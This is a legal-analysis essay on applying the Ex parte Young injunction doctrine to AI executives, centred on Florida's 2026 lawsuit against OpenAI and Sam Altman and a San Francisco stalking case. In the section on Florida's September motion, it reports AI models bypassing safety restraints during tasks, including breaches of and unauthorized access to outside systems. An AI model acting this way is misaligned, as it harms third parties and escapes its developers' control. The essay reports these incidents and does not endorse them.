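# Suing AI executives instead of the company: could the Ex parte Young injunction model restrain unlawful AI deployment?

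## What Ex parte Young decided and how it works

*Ex parte Young*, a 1908 US Supreme Court decision, is the leading authority for lawsuits that ask a federal court to stop a state official from breaking federal law. Plaintiffs generally cannot sue a state without its consent, but *Ex parte Young* lets them sue the responsible official instead and obtain an order governing that official's future conduct. Plaintiffs have often relied on it, including in disputes over welfare benefits, telephone charges and abortion.

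A similar order might be useful against a developer, meaning a company that builds AI models. If a court can order an attorney general to stop enforcing an unlawful statute, perhaps it can also order a developer's chief executive to stop an unlawful deployment, meaning making an AI system available or putting it to use. How far the comparison holds depends on what the Court decided in 1908, and much of that decision addresses a problem that arises only with governments.

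### The legal terms

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. A "temporary" or "preliminary" injunction lasts only until the court decides the case. Lawyers call injunctions prospective relief because they govern future conduct, whereas damages compensate for past harm. Injunctions belong to equity, a body of law that English judges developed to provide remedies when those available in the ordinary courts were inadequate. Before granting an injunction, judges still ask whether the plaintiff has an adequate remedy "at law", such as a claim for money or a defense at an ordinary trial.

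A court can hold a person who disobeys an injunction in contempt and fine or jail them, often only until they comply. The threat of jail is the main practical reason to seek an order against a named individual, since a court can fine an institution but cannot jail it.

A cause of action is a particular plaintiff's legal right to bring a particular claim to court. Conduct can be unlawful without giving everyone who objects to it such a right. A legislature may, for instance, leave enforcement of a statute entirely to a public agency.

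Sovereign immunity is the rule that nobody can sue a government without its consent. Alexander Hamilton, defending the proposed Constitution, called it "inherent in the nature of sovereignty". The Supreme Court's *Edelman v. Jordan* (1974) recounts how the rule came to apply to the states. In 1793 the Court allowed two citizens of South Carolina to sue Georgia over a debt. The ruling caused an outcry, and five years later President John Adams announced the Eleventh Amendment, which denies federal courts power over suits against a state by citizens of another state or of a foreign country. The amendment does not mention suits by a state's own citizens, but since 1890 the Court has held that the immunity covers those too.

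Corporate personhood is the rule that a company is a legal person, separate from its managers and owners, that can sue and be sued. A company has no sovereign immunity, the obstacle that led to Ex parte Young, so anyone with a good claim against a private AI developer can sue the developer itself. A plaintiff who names the executives needs some other reason for doing so.

### Minnesota's railroad rates

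In September 1906, Minnesota's Railroad and Warehouse Commission reduced the rates for carrying general merchandise within the state. A statute of April 4, 1907, then cut the maximum passenger fare from three cents a mile to two. The railroads complied with both measures, but not with a statute of April 18, 1907, which set maximum rates for certain commodities and was to take effect on June 1.

The penalties reached individuals as well as companies. An officer, agent or representative of a railroad who violated the passenger-fare act committed a felony and risked a fine of up to $5,000, up to five years in the state prison, or both. Every ticket sold above the limit counted as a separate violation. Under the commodity act, officers, directors, agents and employees faced up to 90 days in the county jail, including those who only advised the company to disobey. A company that violated the Commission's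 orders owed between $2,500 and $5,000 for a first offense and up to $10,000 for each later one.

On May 31, the day before the commodity act was to take effect, railroad shareholders filed nine suits in the federal circuit court in Minnesota. The one that became famous concerned the Northern Pacific Railway. Its shareholders Charles Perkins and David Shepard alleged that the new rates were so low that they took the company's property without due process of law, in violation of the Fourteenth Amendment. They also said they had asked the company's president and managing directors to stop obeying the rate measures and to challenge them in court. The managers had refused. According to the shareholders, they feared the penalties, even though they did not think the rates were fair.

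Ex parte Young involved personal penalties for executives from the start. According to the shareholders, these penalties worked very well, and managers chose to obey the state even though they believed it was confiscating their company's property.

The shareholders sued the railway company, the members of the Commission, several shippers who used the line, and Minnesota's attorney general, Edward Young. Neither the Supreme Court's statement of the facts nor the dissent lists the railroad's officers as defendants, although the syllabus, the summary printed above the opinion, describes the suit as one against "the officers of the road". Even so, the temporary injunction that the circuit court issued on September 23, 1907, after a hearing, covered the officers. It forbade the company and its officers, directors, agents and employees to adopt the commodity rates, and it forbade Young to take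 any step to enforce them. The judge had concluded that the commodity rates, on top of the earlier reductions, would leave the companies without a fair return. He left the earlier measures alone because the railroads were already observing them.

The circuit court restrained a private company and the people who ran it without needing a special doctrine. The controversy was entirely about the part of the order that applied to Young.

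Young defied it the next day. He obtained a preliminary writ of mandamus, an order to perform a legal duty, from a state court, commanding the Northern Pacific to publish and charge the commodity rates. The federal court held him in contempt, fined him $100, and ordered him to dismiss the state case. It committed him to the custody of the US marshal until he had paid the fine and dismissed the case. Young answered that he intended no disrespect. He argued that the suit against him was really a suit against Minnesota, that the Eleventh Amendment barred it, and that his duty was to enforce the state's law. He asked the Supreme Court for a writ of habeas corpus, which tests whether a person's detention is lawful.

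### Peckham's reasoning

The Supreme Court ruled against Young, with one justice dissenting. Justice Rufus Peckham's opinion dealt first with the penalties. To test the rates in court, a railroad would have to find an employee willing to break the law. Nobody could be expected to volunteer, because a ticket agent who sold a single ticket above the legal rate might go to prison for five years if the courts later upheld the statute. The penalties had the same effect as a law prohibiting the company from going to court, and the Court held them unconstitutional for that reason alone, whether or not the rates were too low.

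Peckham confined this holding to laws whose validity turns on complicated facts, as the fairness of a railroad rate does. He also quoted, with approval, an earlier remark that heavy penalties would raise a very different question if they applied only after a final ruling on the statute's validity. An injunction comes closer to that sequence, because a judge examines the dispute first, at least provisionally, and the defendant faces punishment only for later disobeying a specific order. People who want AI executives to be personally answerable for unlawful deployments therefore have some reason to prefer injunctions to severe criminal penalties under vague statutes, since the 1908 decision weighs against such penalties.

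On immunity, Peckham had to reconcile two groups of precedents. In the first, plaintiffs had sued officials to make a state perform its contracts, and the Court had treated the state as the real defendant and dismissed the suits. In the second, an official had threatened to seize or injure someone's property under a void law, and the Court had treated the official as an ordinary wrongdoer. Peckham put Young's case in the second group. Young had threatened lawsuits and prosecutions and had not touched the railroad's tracks or land. But in two earlier disputes over railroad rates, from Texas and Nebraska, the Court had approved injunctions that stopped state attorneys general from suing, so Peckham could fairly say that the remedy was "no new invention".

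Peckham attached several limits to the rule. The official must have "some connection with the enforcement of the act". Without that requirement, a plaintiff could test any statute by suing any convenient official, and Peckham gave the example of a state superintendent of schools. Young had the connection because Minnesota law gave him, as attorney general, a general power to enforce the state's statutes, and he had shown that he meant to use it.

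The order could forbid an official to act, but it could compel an act only where the law left the official no choice. A court may not tell an official how to exercise discretion, and a federal court may not enjoin a state court or a grand jury. Judges should grant such injunctions only where the case is "reasonably free from doubt".

The last objection was that the railroad had an adequate remedy at law because it could break the statute once and raise its constitutional argument in defense. Peckham thought this unrealistic. The prosecutor might decline to bring a test case, a jury could hardly work out a railroad's costs and earnings, and the company might carry freight for several years at a loss it could never recover.

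### Harlan's dissent

Justice John Marshall Harlan thought the majority had let a plaintiff do indirectly what the Eleventh Amendment forbids. In his view, the shareholders sought relief from Young only as attorney general, and their purpose was to "tie the hands of the State". Because a state can appear in court only through its officers, he reasoned, an order that keeps its chief law officer out of court keeps the state out too. Harlan saw no reason why a federal judge who could do this to an attorney general could not also do it to the governor, the district attorneys or the members of a jury.

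Harlan also denied that the railroad needed the federal court's help. State judges swear to uphold the federal Constitution, and the company could have argued its case before them and, if it lost, taken the case to the Supreme Court. In the meantime it ran little risk, because Young's mandamus case sought no penalties and the federal injunction already prevented the company from adopting the rates. Harlan was willing to assume that the Minnesota statutes were harsh and partly invalid, but he objected to the means of attacking them.

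The dissent seems right about what the injunction did, since the order was useful only because it stopped Minnesota. The better argument for the majority is that, under the opposite rule, a state could keep a void law in force for years by setting the penalties so high that nobody dared to break it. Harlan's observation that states act only through people also holds for companies, so an order telling a chief executive to halt a deployment will in practice restrain the company. This effect was a constitutional objection when the order restrained a state, but not when it restrains a company, which has no immunity to protect.

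### The stripping fiction

Peckham's answer to the immunity problem has become known as a fiction. He reasoned that the federal Constitution is superior to state law, so a state statute that conflicts with it is void and cannot authorize anyone to do anything. An official who enforces the statute therefore acts without the state's authority and is, in the words of the opinion, "stripped of his official or representative character". Anyone the official threatens to injure may sue him as an individual. The state cannot extend its own immunity to him, because it never had the power to permit the violation. The suit is therefore not against the state, and the Eleventh Amendment does not bar it.

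The difficulty comes from the Fourteenth Amendment, on which the shareholders based their case. It forbids a *state* to deprive a person of property without due process of law. A private citizen who repeatedly files baseless lawsuits against a railroad may commit some other wrong, but does not violate that amendment. Young's enforcement of the rates therefore had to be the state's act to violate the amendment, and his own act for the court to have power over him. Peckham did not explain how it could be both. He said the Court would assume that the Eleventh and Fourteenth Amendments were both in full force, and that the case did not require it to decide whether the Fourteenth had altered the Eleventh.

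Later practice has made the fiction more visible. If an injunction against an official were truly personal, it would lapse when the official left office. But in the Supreme Court's 1974 case Edelman v. Jordan, Joel Edelman, the director of the Illinois Department of Public Aid, had inherited both the litigation and the injunction from the former directors whom the plaintiff had originally sued.

The puzzle does not arise with a private executive, who does not act as a state official and whose employer has no sovereign immunity that could extend to the executive. Whether a court may restrain the executive depends on the ordinary rules about who is liable for a wrong.

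### Two holdings in one case

In Ex parte Young, the Supreme Court held that sovereign immunity does not bar a suit for an injunction against an official who is about to enforce an unconstitutional law. It also held that the railroad's shareholders were entitled to ask for that injunction, because the threatened prosecutions counted as an injury to property and no ordinary remedy would have protected the shareholders in time. Scholars still dispute where this right to sue comes from.

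The first holding does not help a plaintiff challenging a private company's conduct, because a company has no immunity to overcome. People who propose the Young model for private companies usually have this holding in mind, since it stops an individual from sheltering behind an institution. The plaintiff would instead need an equivalent of the second holding, which does not automatically extend to private companies. The railroad faced prosecution under a statute that it said was void, and it went to court to stop the government from enforcing that statute. A person who objects to an AI deployment is usually not facing prosecution. That person wants a court to restrain someone else's private business, and must find a law that grants the right to ask for this.

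In 1908, the Ex parte Young doctrine protected a large company from regulation, at the request of its shareholders. An AI developer could use it in much the same way today to try to block a state AI law. This is the reverse of using the model against AI executives to restrain unlawful deployment.

### The modern test and its limits

The current test comes from *Verizon Maryland v. Public Service Commission of Maryland* (2002). Maryland's utility commission had ordered the telephone company Verizon to pay a competitor for certain calls to internet providers. Verizon sued the individual commissioners, arguing that the order violated federal telecommunications law. Justice Antonin Scalia called the test a "straightforward inquiry". A court asks only whether the plaintiff alleges an "ongoing" breach of federal law and whether the order would govern future conduct. The lower court had doubted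 Verizon's argument about federal law, but Scalia explained that this did not matter at this stage because the inquiry does not extend to the merits of the claim.

In the same decision, the justices rejected the commission's argument that the court lacked jurisdiction because the federal statute gave Verizon no right to sue. They replied that the lack of a valid cause of action does not take away a court's power to hear a case, though it can still defeat the plaintiff later.

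An "ongoing" violation includes one that is about to happen. Young had not yet enforced the commodity act when the shareholders sued him, and a credible threat of enforcement was enough. This would matter for an AI system that a developer has announced but not released.

Justice Anthony Kennedy agreed with the result in Verizon's case but warned that the test is less simple than it looks. In an earlier dispute between Idaho and the Coeur d'Alene Tribe, seven justices had accepted roughly the same test but split four to three over whether the tribe had met it. Kennedy wanted courts to also weigh the state's sovereign interests. Otherwise, he wrote, "the Eleventh Amendment, and not Ex parte Young, would become the legal fiction".

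The line between past and future comes from *Edelman*. Federal rules then required states to decide applications for aid to elderly, blind and disabled people within 30 or 45 days. Illinois took longer, and John Jordan, who had applied for disability benefits, waited almost four months. A district court ordered state officials to meet the deadlines in future and to pay the benefits they had wrongly withheld between July 1968 and April 1971. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court left the order about future conduct in place but struck down the back payments. The money would come from the state treasury and not from the officials' pockets, so the award closely resembled damages against Illinois itself, even though it was called "equitable restitution".

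Complying with a valid injunction may still cost a state a lot of money. Justice William Rehnquist accepted such costs as an "ancillary effect" of obeying the law in the future, and he conceded that the difference between permitted and forbidden relief would often be less clear than that between day and night. The rule exists to protect state treasuries. A court that finds a private company liable can order it to pay for past harm and to change its conduct, if the governing statute allows both.

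The doctrine also covers only violations of federal law. In *Pennhurst State School & Hosp. v. Halderman* (1984), a suit about an institution for people with intellectual disabilities, the plaintiffs relied in part on Pennsylvania law. The Supreme Court reasoned that Ex parte Young exists to uphold the supremacy of federal law, so "the entire basis for the doctrine" disappears when an official has violated only state law. A federal court that told state officials how to follow their own state's law would intrude on the state without serving any federal purpose. This limit, too, comes from state immunity, so it does not stop a court from enforcing a state's consumer-protection law against a private developer. It would matter a good deal, however, if the defendant were a state official who used an AI system.

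Congress can displace the remedy. In *Seminole Tribe of Florida v. Florida* (1996), a federal statute on tribal gambling set out a detailed but rather mild procedure for dealing with a state that would not negotiate with a tribe. The Court concluded that Congress had not meant to let tribes bypass that procedure by seeking a general injunction against a state official. Verizon's opponents made the same argument but lost, according to FindLaw's text of the opinion, because nothing in the telecommunications statute showed a similar intention. The more specific a statute's enforcement procedure is, the harder it is to argue that a court may add a broader one.

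The requirement that the official have a role in enforcement was decisive in the Supreme Court's *Whole Woman's Health v. Jackson* (2021). Texas had prohibited abortion once a physician detected a fetal heartbeat, although the Court's precedents still protected abortion at that stage. The legislature left enforcement to private citizens, who could sue anyone who performed or assisted a prohibited abortion. Abortion providers who wanted to challenge the law in advance therefore had trouble finding an official to sue. They sued a state judge, a court clerk, the attorney general, four licensing officials and one private opponent of abortion.

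The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the case could not proceed against most of these defendants. Judges and clerks handle disputes and are not adversaries of the people who bring them. The providers could not identify any power of the attorney general to enforce the law, and the private defendant had sworn that he did not intend to sue them. Even if the attorney general had such a power, Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote, an injunction against him could not bind every private person who might sue, because a court cannot go beyond the named defendants and "enjoin the world at large". Eight of the nine justices let the case continue against the licensing officials, who appeared to have a duty to discipline doctors for violations. But the Texas Supreme Court decided in 2022 that these officials had no such power, and the federal challenge failed.

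The Texas case shows how much depends on the choice of defendant. The providers had a serious constitutional argument and could show that the law was already affecting their work, but they still failed because there was no person whose actions a court could usefully restrain. A company, too, can divide responsibility among a board, a chief executive, a safety committee and the engineers who deploy a model.

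In 2011, the Supreme Court allowed a Virginia state agency to sue the state's own officials under Ex parte Young (Shapiro, 2011), so public bodies as well as private parties can use the doctrine.

### Conditions for applying the model to AI executives

Taken from these cases and adapted to a private company, the model needs the following:

- **A defendant with a real role.** The executive must take part in the deployment or have authority over it. A senior title is not enough, just as Peckham would not have accepted a superintendent of schools.
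- **A violation of existing law.** The deployment must break a law that binds the defendant, or be about to do so. A court cannot issue the order merely because the system is dangerous.
- **A plaintiff with a cause of action.** Some law must entitle this plaintiff to ask for an injunction, and an award of money afterward must be an inadequate substitute.
- **An order about future conduct that a judge can enforce.** The executive must be able to tell what the order forbids, and the judge must be able to tell whether the executive has obeyed.
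- **No exclusive statutory procedure.** If the legislature has laid down a narrower way of enforcing the law in question, a court may refuse to go beyond it.
- **A reason to sue the individual.** In 1908 the reason was that the state had immunity. A private developer has none, so the plaintiff must show that an order against the executive would add something to an order against the company. Where a government operates the system, immunity becomes an issue again.

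## The case for court orders against named AI executives

Supporters of court orders against both AI companies and their executives argue that courts already enforce injunctions through individuals, and that a very rich company may treat a fine as a cost of doing business. Two lawsuits from 2026 took this approach. Florida sued OpenAI, which develops the chatbot ChatGPT, and Sam Altman, its chief executive and co-founder. In San Francisco, a woman using the name Jane Doe asked a court for an urgent order against Altman and four OpenAI companies.

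Neither plaintiff needs Ex parte Young, because both rely on state law and neither OpenAI nor Altman has sovereign immunity. The suits resemble the 1908 case mainly in that they name a person whose decisions a court could control.

### Why name a person

Courts of equity have always given their orders to people. An English chancellor left another court's judgment in place but could forbid the winning party to collect on it and jail that party for disobeying. A court that enjoins a company today ultimately relies on the same method, because the company cannot withdraw a model from the public unless one person decides to do so and another switches it off. On this view, the plaintiff should name the decision-maker from the start.

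Naming the executive can also be fairer to them. A named defendant receives the court papers, can dispute the evidence and can ask the judge to narrow the order. An executive who is not a party may have to defend their conduct for the first time at a contempt hearing, where they could be fined or jailed.

An executive probably could not avoid responsibility by arguing that the decision belonged to the company. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), Captain George Little of the US Navy had seized a Danish ship on instructions from the president's administration. Congress had authorized the seizure of American ships sailing to French ports, and this ship was sailing from one. The Supreme Court held that the instructions could not make an unlawful seizure lawful, and that Little owed damages himself. A president's orders seem a stronger defense than a board's approval, and they did not protect Little.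 Company law has a similar principle, the participation rule, which makes officers liable for wrongs they personally committed, directed or approved.

Congress later reimbursed Little, and companies often do the same for their officers. This is one reason to prefer an injunction to a personal damages award, because an executive who disobeys an injunction can be jailed for contempt, and the company cannot serve that time for them.

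Some legal scholars place *Ex parte Young* itself in an older tradition of this kind. John Harrison, in *Ex parte Young* (2008), argues that the Supreme Court created neither a new right to sue nor an exception to sovereign immunity, because the railroad's shareholders used an existing remedy in equity that let a person facing an unlawful suit ask for an order stopping it. James Pfander and Jacob Wentzel, in *The Common Law Origins of Ex parte Young* (2020), trace the injunction to the writs that common-law judges had long used to supervise officials. Both accounts present the 1908 injunction as a development of existing remedies, which makes it less dependent on the stripping fiction. This helps the comparison with AI executives, because the older practice of holding individuals to the law also applies to them.

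Harrison's reading also limits the comparison. If the injunction against Young was essentially a way of raising a defense early, its closest private equivalent is an order that stops someone from bringing a wrongful lawsuit. A plaintiff who wants to stop a company from offering a product needs a different legal basis. The ordinary law of personal wrongdoing can provide one that is sounder than Peckham's reasoning about immunity.

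The argument about incentives comes from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that fines may not deter a company with enormous resources, so executives should be held personally responsible. He mainly proposes new liability rules, which a legislature would have to enact. An injunction under existing law is milder, since it places little burden on executives unless they disobey it.

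The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) puts OpenAI's valuation at more than $850 billion. The main Florida statute in the case allows a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, so a court would have to impose the maximum for 850,000 violations before the penalties reached one percent of that valuation. But the state also alleges that ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida. If a court counted each user as a separate violation, the maximum would come to tens of billions of dollars, a large sum even for OpenAI. Aguirre's point is therefore strongest where a court is likely to find few violations, or where the money would arrive years after a harmful deployment.

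Supporters of personal orders can also point to OpenAI's structure. According to the Florida Attorney General's Office, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation governs the group and sets its safety mission. A public benefit corporation builds and markets the products, an operating company runs ChatGPT subscriptions, a fourth entity is the operating company's direct parent, and a fifth owns the intellectual property. If a plaintiff sues one of them, it may respond that another made the decision. The state alleges that Altman is chief executive of both the nonprofit and the for-profit sides, so an order against him would cover the decision whichever entity made it.

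A plaintiff can deal with the same problem by suing every company in the group, as Florida did. An order that names only an executive can also end up restraining someone who no longer runs the company. An injunction against Altman alone would have done so for four days in 2023, between November 17, when OpenAI's board fired him, and November 21, when it reinstated him. Supporters therefore have a better case for adding an executive to an order than for suing an executive instead of the company.

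### Florida's ten claims

Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier sued five OpenAI entities and Altman on June 1, 2026, in the circuit court for Highlands County. Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence* lists the case as number 2026-CA-000295. Uthmeier's role is the opposite of Edward Young's in 1908, because he is asking a court to restrain a company and its chief executive for breaking state law.

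The state alleges that OpenAI and Altman marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing it was neither. It blames the chatbot for encouraging suicides, fostering dependence among teenagers and weakening users' critical thinking. It also alleges that ChatGPT gave Phoenix Ikner information about a pistol before the shooting at Florida State University on April 17, 2025, in which two people died. The Florida Attorney General's Office said in a press release that state prosecutors had opened a separate criminal investigation after reviewing Ikner's conversations with ChatGPT.

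The state brings ten counts. The first four rely on Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act (FDUTPA), a consumer-protection statute. Count IV also relies on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a federal law on collecting personal information from children under 13.

| Count | Claim | Altman a defendant? | What the state seeks under the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Unfair and immoral practices (FDUTPA) | Yes | Injunction, civil penalties, damages |
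| II | Unconscionable practices (FDUTPA) | Yes | Injunction, civil penalties, damages |
| III | Deceptive practices (FDUTPA) | Yes | Injunction, civil penalties, damages |
| IV | Unfair practices through breaches of COPPA (FDUTPA) | Yes | Injunction, civil penalties, damages |
| V | Negligence | Yes | Damages |
| VI | Gross negligence | Yes | Damages, possibly punitive |
| VII | Strict liability for a defective design | Yes | Damages, possibly punitive |
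| VIII | Strict liability for failure to warn | Yes | Damages, possibly punitive |
| IX | Fraudulent misrepresentation | No | Damages |
| X | Public nuisance | Yes | Injunction and money |

Nine of the ten counts include Altman, but the state seeks an injunction under only five of those nine. Under the negligence and product-liability counts, it seeks money for past harm. An order against Altman personally over future deployments therefore depends on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act (FDUTPA) and on public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right common to the public.

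Count IX, the fraud count, does not name Altman, although the state spends many pages accusing him of dishonesty. It even quotes his description of GPT-5, a later ChatGPT model, as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". The count concerns assurances about teenagers' safety, including a social media post from OpenAI's own account, and the state seems to have brought it only against the speaker. The state was less careful in Count III, where it accuses all the defendants together of making deceptive statements.

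### What Altman allegedly did

The complaint's general allegations about Altman are in three paragraphs. In paragraph 15, the state alleges that he "personally directed" ChatGPT's design and safety policies, as well as how OpenAI built it and made it available in Florida. In paragraph 42, it alleges that he personally chose which features went into production. Paragraph 28, the broadest, is meant to show why a Florida court has power over a California resident. There the state alleges that Altman took part in creating, directing, delivering or approving the unlawful conduct, that he controlled and ratified it, and that he "continues to engage in these activities today".

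These paragraphs follow the participation rule closely, so if they are true, Altman is responsible for ChatGPT in the way the law requires. Their weakness is that they are conclusions, and a lawyer could write nearly the same sentences about the chief executive of any company that makes one main product.

The state is more specific about GPT-4o, the ChatGPT model that OpenAI launched in 2024. It alleges that after learning Google was about to release a competing model, OpenAI moved its own launch to the day before and spent one week on safety tests that should have taken months. According to paragraph 165, when safety staff asked for more time, "Altman personally overruled them". In its gross negligence claim, the state alleges that Altman pushed the release through although he knew, or should have known, of the danger.

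If Florida can prove this, it will have what the plaintiffs in the Texas abortion case lacked, a particular person who made a particular decision that a court could have restrained. But the evidence in the complaint is thin. The only footnote in paragraph 165 follows an employee's remark about the rushed launch, and the state gives no separate source for the claim that Altman overruled the staff. The state pleads the defendants' public statements from personal knowledge and everything else on "information and belief". Many of its allegations about Altman come from an April 2026 *New Yorker* article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz.

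Other allegations concern what Altman told colleagues about safety reviews. In December 2022, the state alleges, he assured OpenAI's board that a safety panel had approved many features of the forthcoming GPT-4. The board asked for proof and learned that some features had no approval. In 2023 he allegedly told OpenAI's president that the company's lawyers thought another model did not need a safety review. Asked about this, the general counsel replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression". These incidents would help show that Altman was personally involved in deciding what OpenAI could release.

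The state also describes Altman's first company, his departure from the startup investor Y Combinator and his firing by OpenAI's board. That history may affect whether a jury believes him, but it is weak evidence of who approved a given deployment. An injunction also concerns future conduct, but the most detailed allegation is about a launch two years before the lawsuit. So Florida would have to prove that Altman still makes these decisions and is likely to make them in the same way.

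### The orders Florida sought in June

In June, Florida asked for three permanent injunctions, which the court could grant only after deciding the case. Each would apply to the "Defendants", a term that includes Altman, so they would bind him personally if the court granted them as written.

The broadest order would forbid the practices described in the complaint that violate FDUTPA or Florida's nuisance statutes. Another would forbid the defendants to misrepresent ChatGPT's risks or fail to warn about them. The most precise would bar OpenAI from collecting data from children under 13 without telling parents what it collects and obtaining verifiable consent. OpenAI would also have to let parents review the information and refuse further use, and it would have to keep the information secure. It could not require more information from a child than is necessary to use the service.

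A judge could check compliance with the data order fairly easily, because its terms closely follow existing federal rules. The general order is much harder to apply. Among other things, it would forbid offering a product "without adequate safety testing", and the state does not define "adequate". Altman could face contempt without knowing beforehand how many weeks of testing the judge expected.

None of the three orders would expressly stop OpenAI from training a new model.

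### Back to state court

OpenAI moved the case to federal court. Florida had tried to prevent this by stating in its complaint that it brought no federal claims and cited federal statutes only to support its claims under Florida law. But Count IV depended on alleged violations of COPPA. By mid-July the case was before Judge Aileen Cannon in Fort Pierce, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). Florida asked her to return it to state court and pointed out that many of the alleged practices, such as misleading statements about testing and reliability, had nothing to do with COPPA.

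*Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the state's lawyers called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and "preposterous" and accused the company of trying to delay the case. Florida won this dispute when a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, September 14, 2026).

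The case has little to do with the doctrine of Ex parte Young, as its return to state court confirms. A state court will apply state law to a private company and its chief executive at the request of a state official.

### The motion for a temporary injunction

On September 28, Florida asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) describes six requests, one about the development of new models and five about how OpenAI offers ChatGPT to the public.

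| What Florida asked for in September | What it would restrain | Did Florida ask for it in June? |
|---|---|---|
| No new AI models without independent safety guardrails | Development | Not expressly |
| No use of ChatGPT by minors in Florida | Deployment | Not expressly |
| No collection of data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards | Deployment | Yes |
| No misrepresentation of ChatGPT's safety, reliability or accuracy | Marketing of a deployed product | Yes, in similar terms |
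| Limits on ChatGPT's human-like manner, including first-person language | Design of a deployed product | Only through the general order |
| No prolonging of conversations to keep users engaged | Design of a deployed product | Only through the general order |

The requests about deployment fit the lawsuit well. FDUTPA covers "trade or commerce", defined as advertising, soliciting, providing, offering or distributing something. OpenAI does all of this with ChatGPT in Florida. A model in training is different because nobody in Florida can use it yet and OpenAI may never release it. The state would need to argue that unsafe development is part of an unfair practice that reaches Florida consumers later, or that it contributes to a public nuisance. Both arguments are possible, but they require a broader reading of the law than an order to keep minors off an existing service would.

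The development request also rests on different evidence. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that the state cites incidents in which OpenAI's models, by the company's own account, bypassed safety restraints while completing tasks. These include a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, attempted hacks of US government websites, and unauthorized access to an Australian health department site. Stan adds an attack on RubyGems, a code-sharing service for programmers. The state also relies on an Axios report, published two days earlier, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic model behavior.

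These incidents give Florida a serious argument that OpenAI does not fully control its systems. But Walker and Lotz note that the tens of thousands of incidents vary in severity and that most of those investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm. The incidents also differ greatly from the conduct alleged in the June complaint, which is mostly about conversations between ChatGPT and consumers. A judge may ask how a breach of Hugging Face is relevant to whether a Florida family was deceived about a chatbot.

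Reports differ on whether the order would cover Altman. According to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*, Florida asked the court to block both OpenAI and Altman from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors. Stan describes the development request as directed at OpenAI alone. Law360's description is probably right, because Altman is a defendant and Uthmeier has challenged him by name to support the motion. Confirming this would require the text of the proposed order, since a motion can criticize a chief executive and still propose an order that names only companies.

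Florida's most unusual argument is that the defendants want to be restrained. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," the state wrote, according to Stan. The phrase alludes to Ulysses, who had his crew bind him so he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. Uthmeier said in a video that if Altman meant his remarks about slowing down, he could join the state's request.

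The argument has some force on the question of harm. Judges usually weigh how much a temporary order would harm the defendant, and executives who have publicly called for outside limits will find it harder to describe such limits as ruinous. But the argument does not help Florida prove that OpenAI broke the law, and a chief executive who wants rules for every developer has not agreed to stop while competitors continue. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, made a similar point to Walker and Lotz, saying the company was committed to working with Florida and other states on policies that apply to the whole industry, "not just one company".

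Walker and Lotz report that OpenAI had recently announced a pause in training its most capable models and would resume only when it had additional safeguards and "alignment improvements", meaning changes that make a model more reliably do what its developers intend. OpenAI could argue that this makes an order unnecessary. Florida could answer that OpenAI alone decides when the safeguards are good enough, and courts are often wary of defendants who stop voluntarily and remain free to start again. The pause would at least make a temporary order on development easier to obey, but it would not affect the requests about ChatGPT, which remained available.

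The motion was pending at the end of September 2026, and news outlets do not appear to have reported a ruling since. Other states sued OpenAI in October. Florida's decision to sue Altman will look more significant if those states have named officers too.

### Jane Doe's request in San Francisco

Unlike Florida, which has its own enforcement powers and whose requests would affect millions of people, Jane Doe is a private plaintiff who wanted OpenAI to cut off one user. The facts below are her allegations, from Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026). A temporary restraining order is a short emergency injunction, and "ex parte" here refers to the urgent procedure, not the 1908 case.

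Doe's former boyfriend used ChatGPT heavily and came to believe that he had found a cure for sleep apnea and that the medical industry was working against him. He used the chatbot to write dozens of false psychological reports about Doe, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues. In August 2025, OpenAI's safety systems flagged his account for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons", and the company deactivated it. OpenAI rejected his appeal after what it called a careful review. The next day it restored the account and apologized for the inconvenience.

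The harassment grew worse, and on November 13 Doe sent OpenAI a formal notice that identified the man as her stalker. OpenAI replied that her report was "extremely serious and troubling", but she heard nothing more. The man left threatening voicemails and used ChatGPT to encode a death threat, which he sent to Doe and her family. Police arrested him in January 2026, and he faced four felony counts, including communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him incompetent and committed him to a mental health facility, but on April 8 it ordered his release because the state had delayed his transfer from jail.

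Doe filed her lawsuit the next day against four OpenAI companies and Altman. Her claims include negligence, product liability and a violation of California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which allows injunctions against unlawful business practices. For the emergency order she relied mainly on negligence. She asked the court to require the defendants to:

- deny the man access to his ChatGPT account and to any other OpenAI product;
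- make sure that he had not opened new accounts;
- tell Doe if he tried to use ChatGPT again;
- warn other potential victims and the police if OpenAI had reason to think he was a threat;
- preserve his full chat logs and account records and give them to Doe.

California judges decide such requests by considering how likely the plaintiff is to win and whether denying or granting the order would do more harm. A strong showing on one can make up for a weaker one on the other. Doe's lawyers argued that she was in immediate danger and that OpenAI could comply without burden. The argument is persuasive for the account ban, which is narrow and easy to check. The demand for complete chat logs is harder to justify, because it would give one person's private conversations to another before any trial.

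Judge Christine Van Aken's court was due to hear the application on April 13, but Doe obtained part of what she wanted before then. On April 9, hours after her lawyers gave notice of the application, OpenAI's lawyers said the company would suspend the account and take some steps to stop the man from opening new ones, pending a full review. It did not commit to warning other potential victims or working with the police. The prospect of a court order apparently led the company to act within a day, after Doe's own report had not done so in five months.

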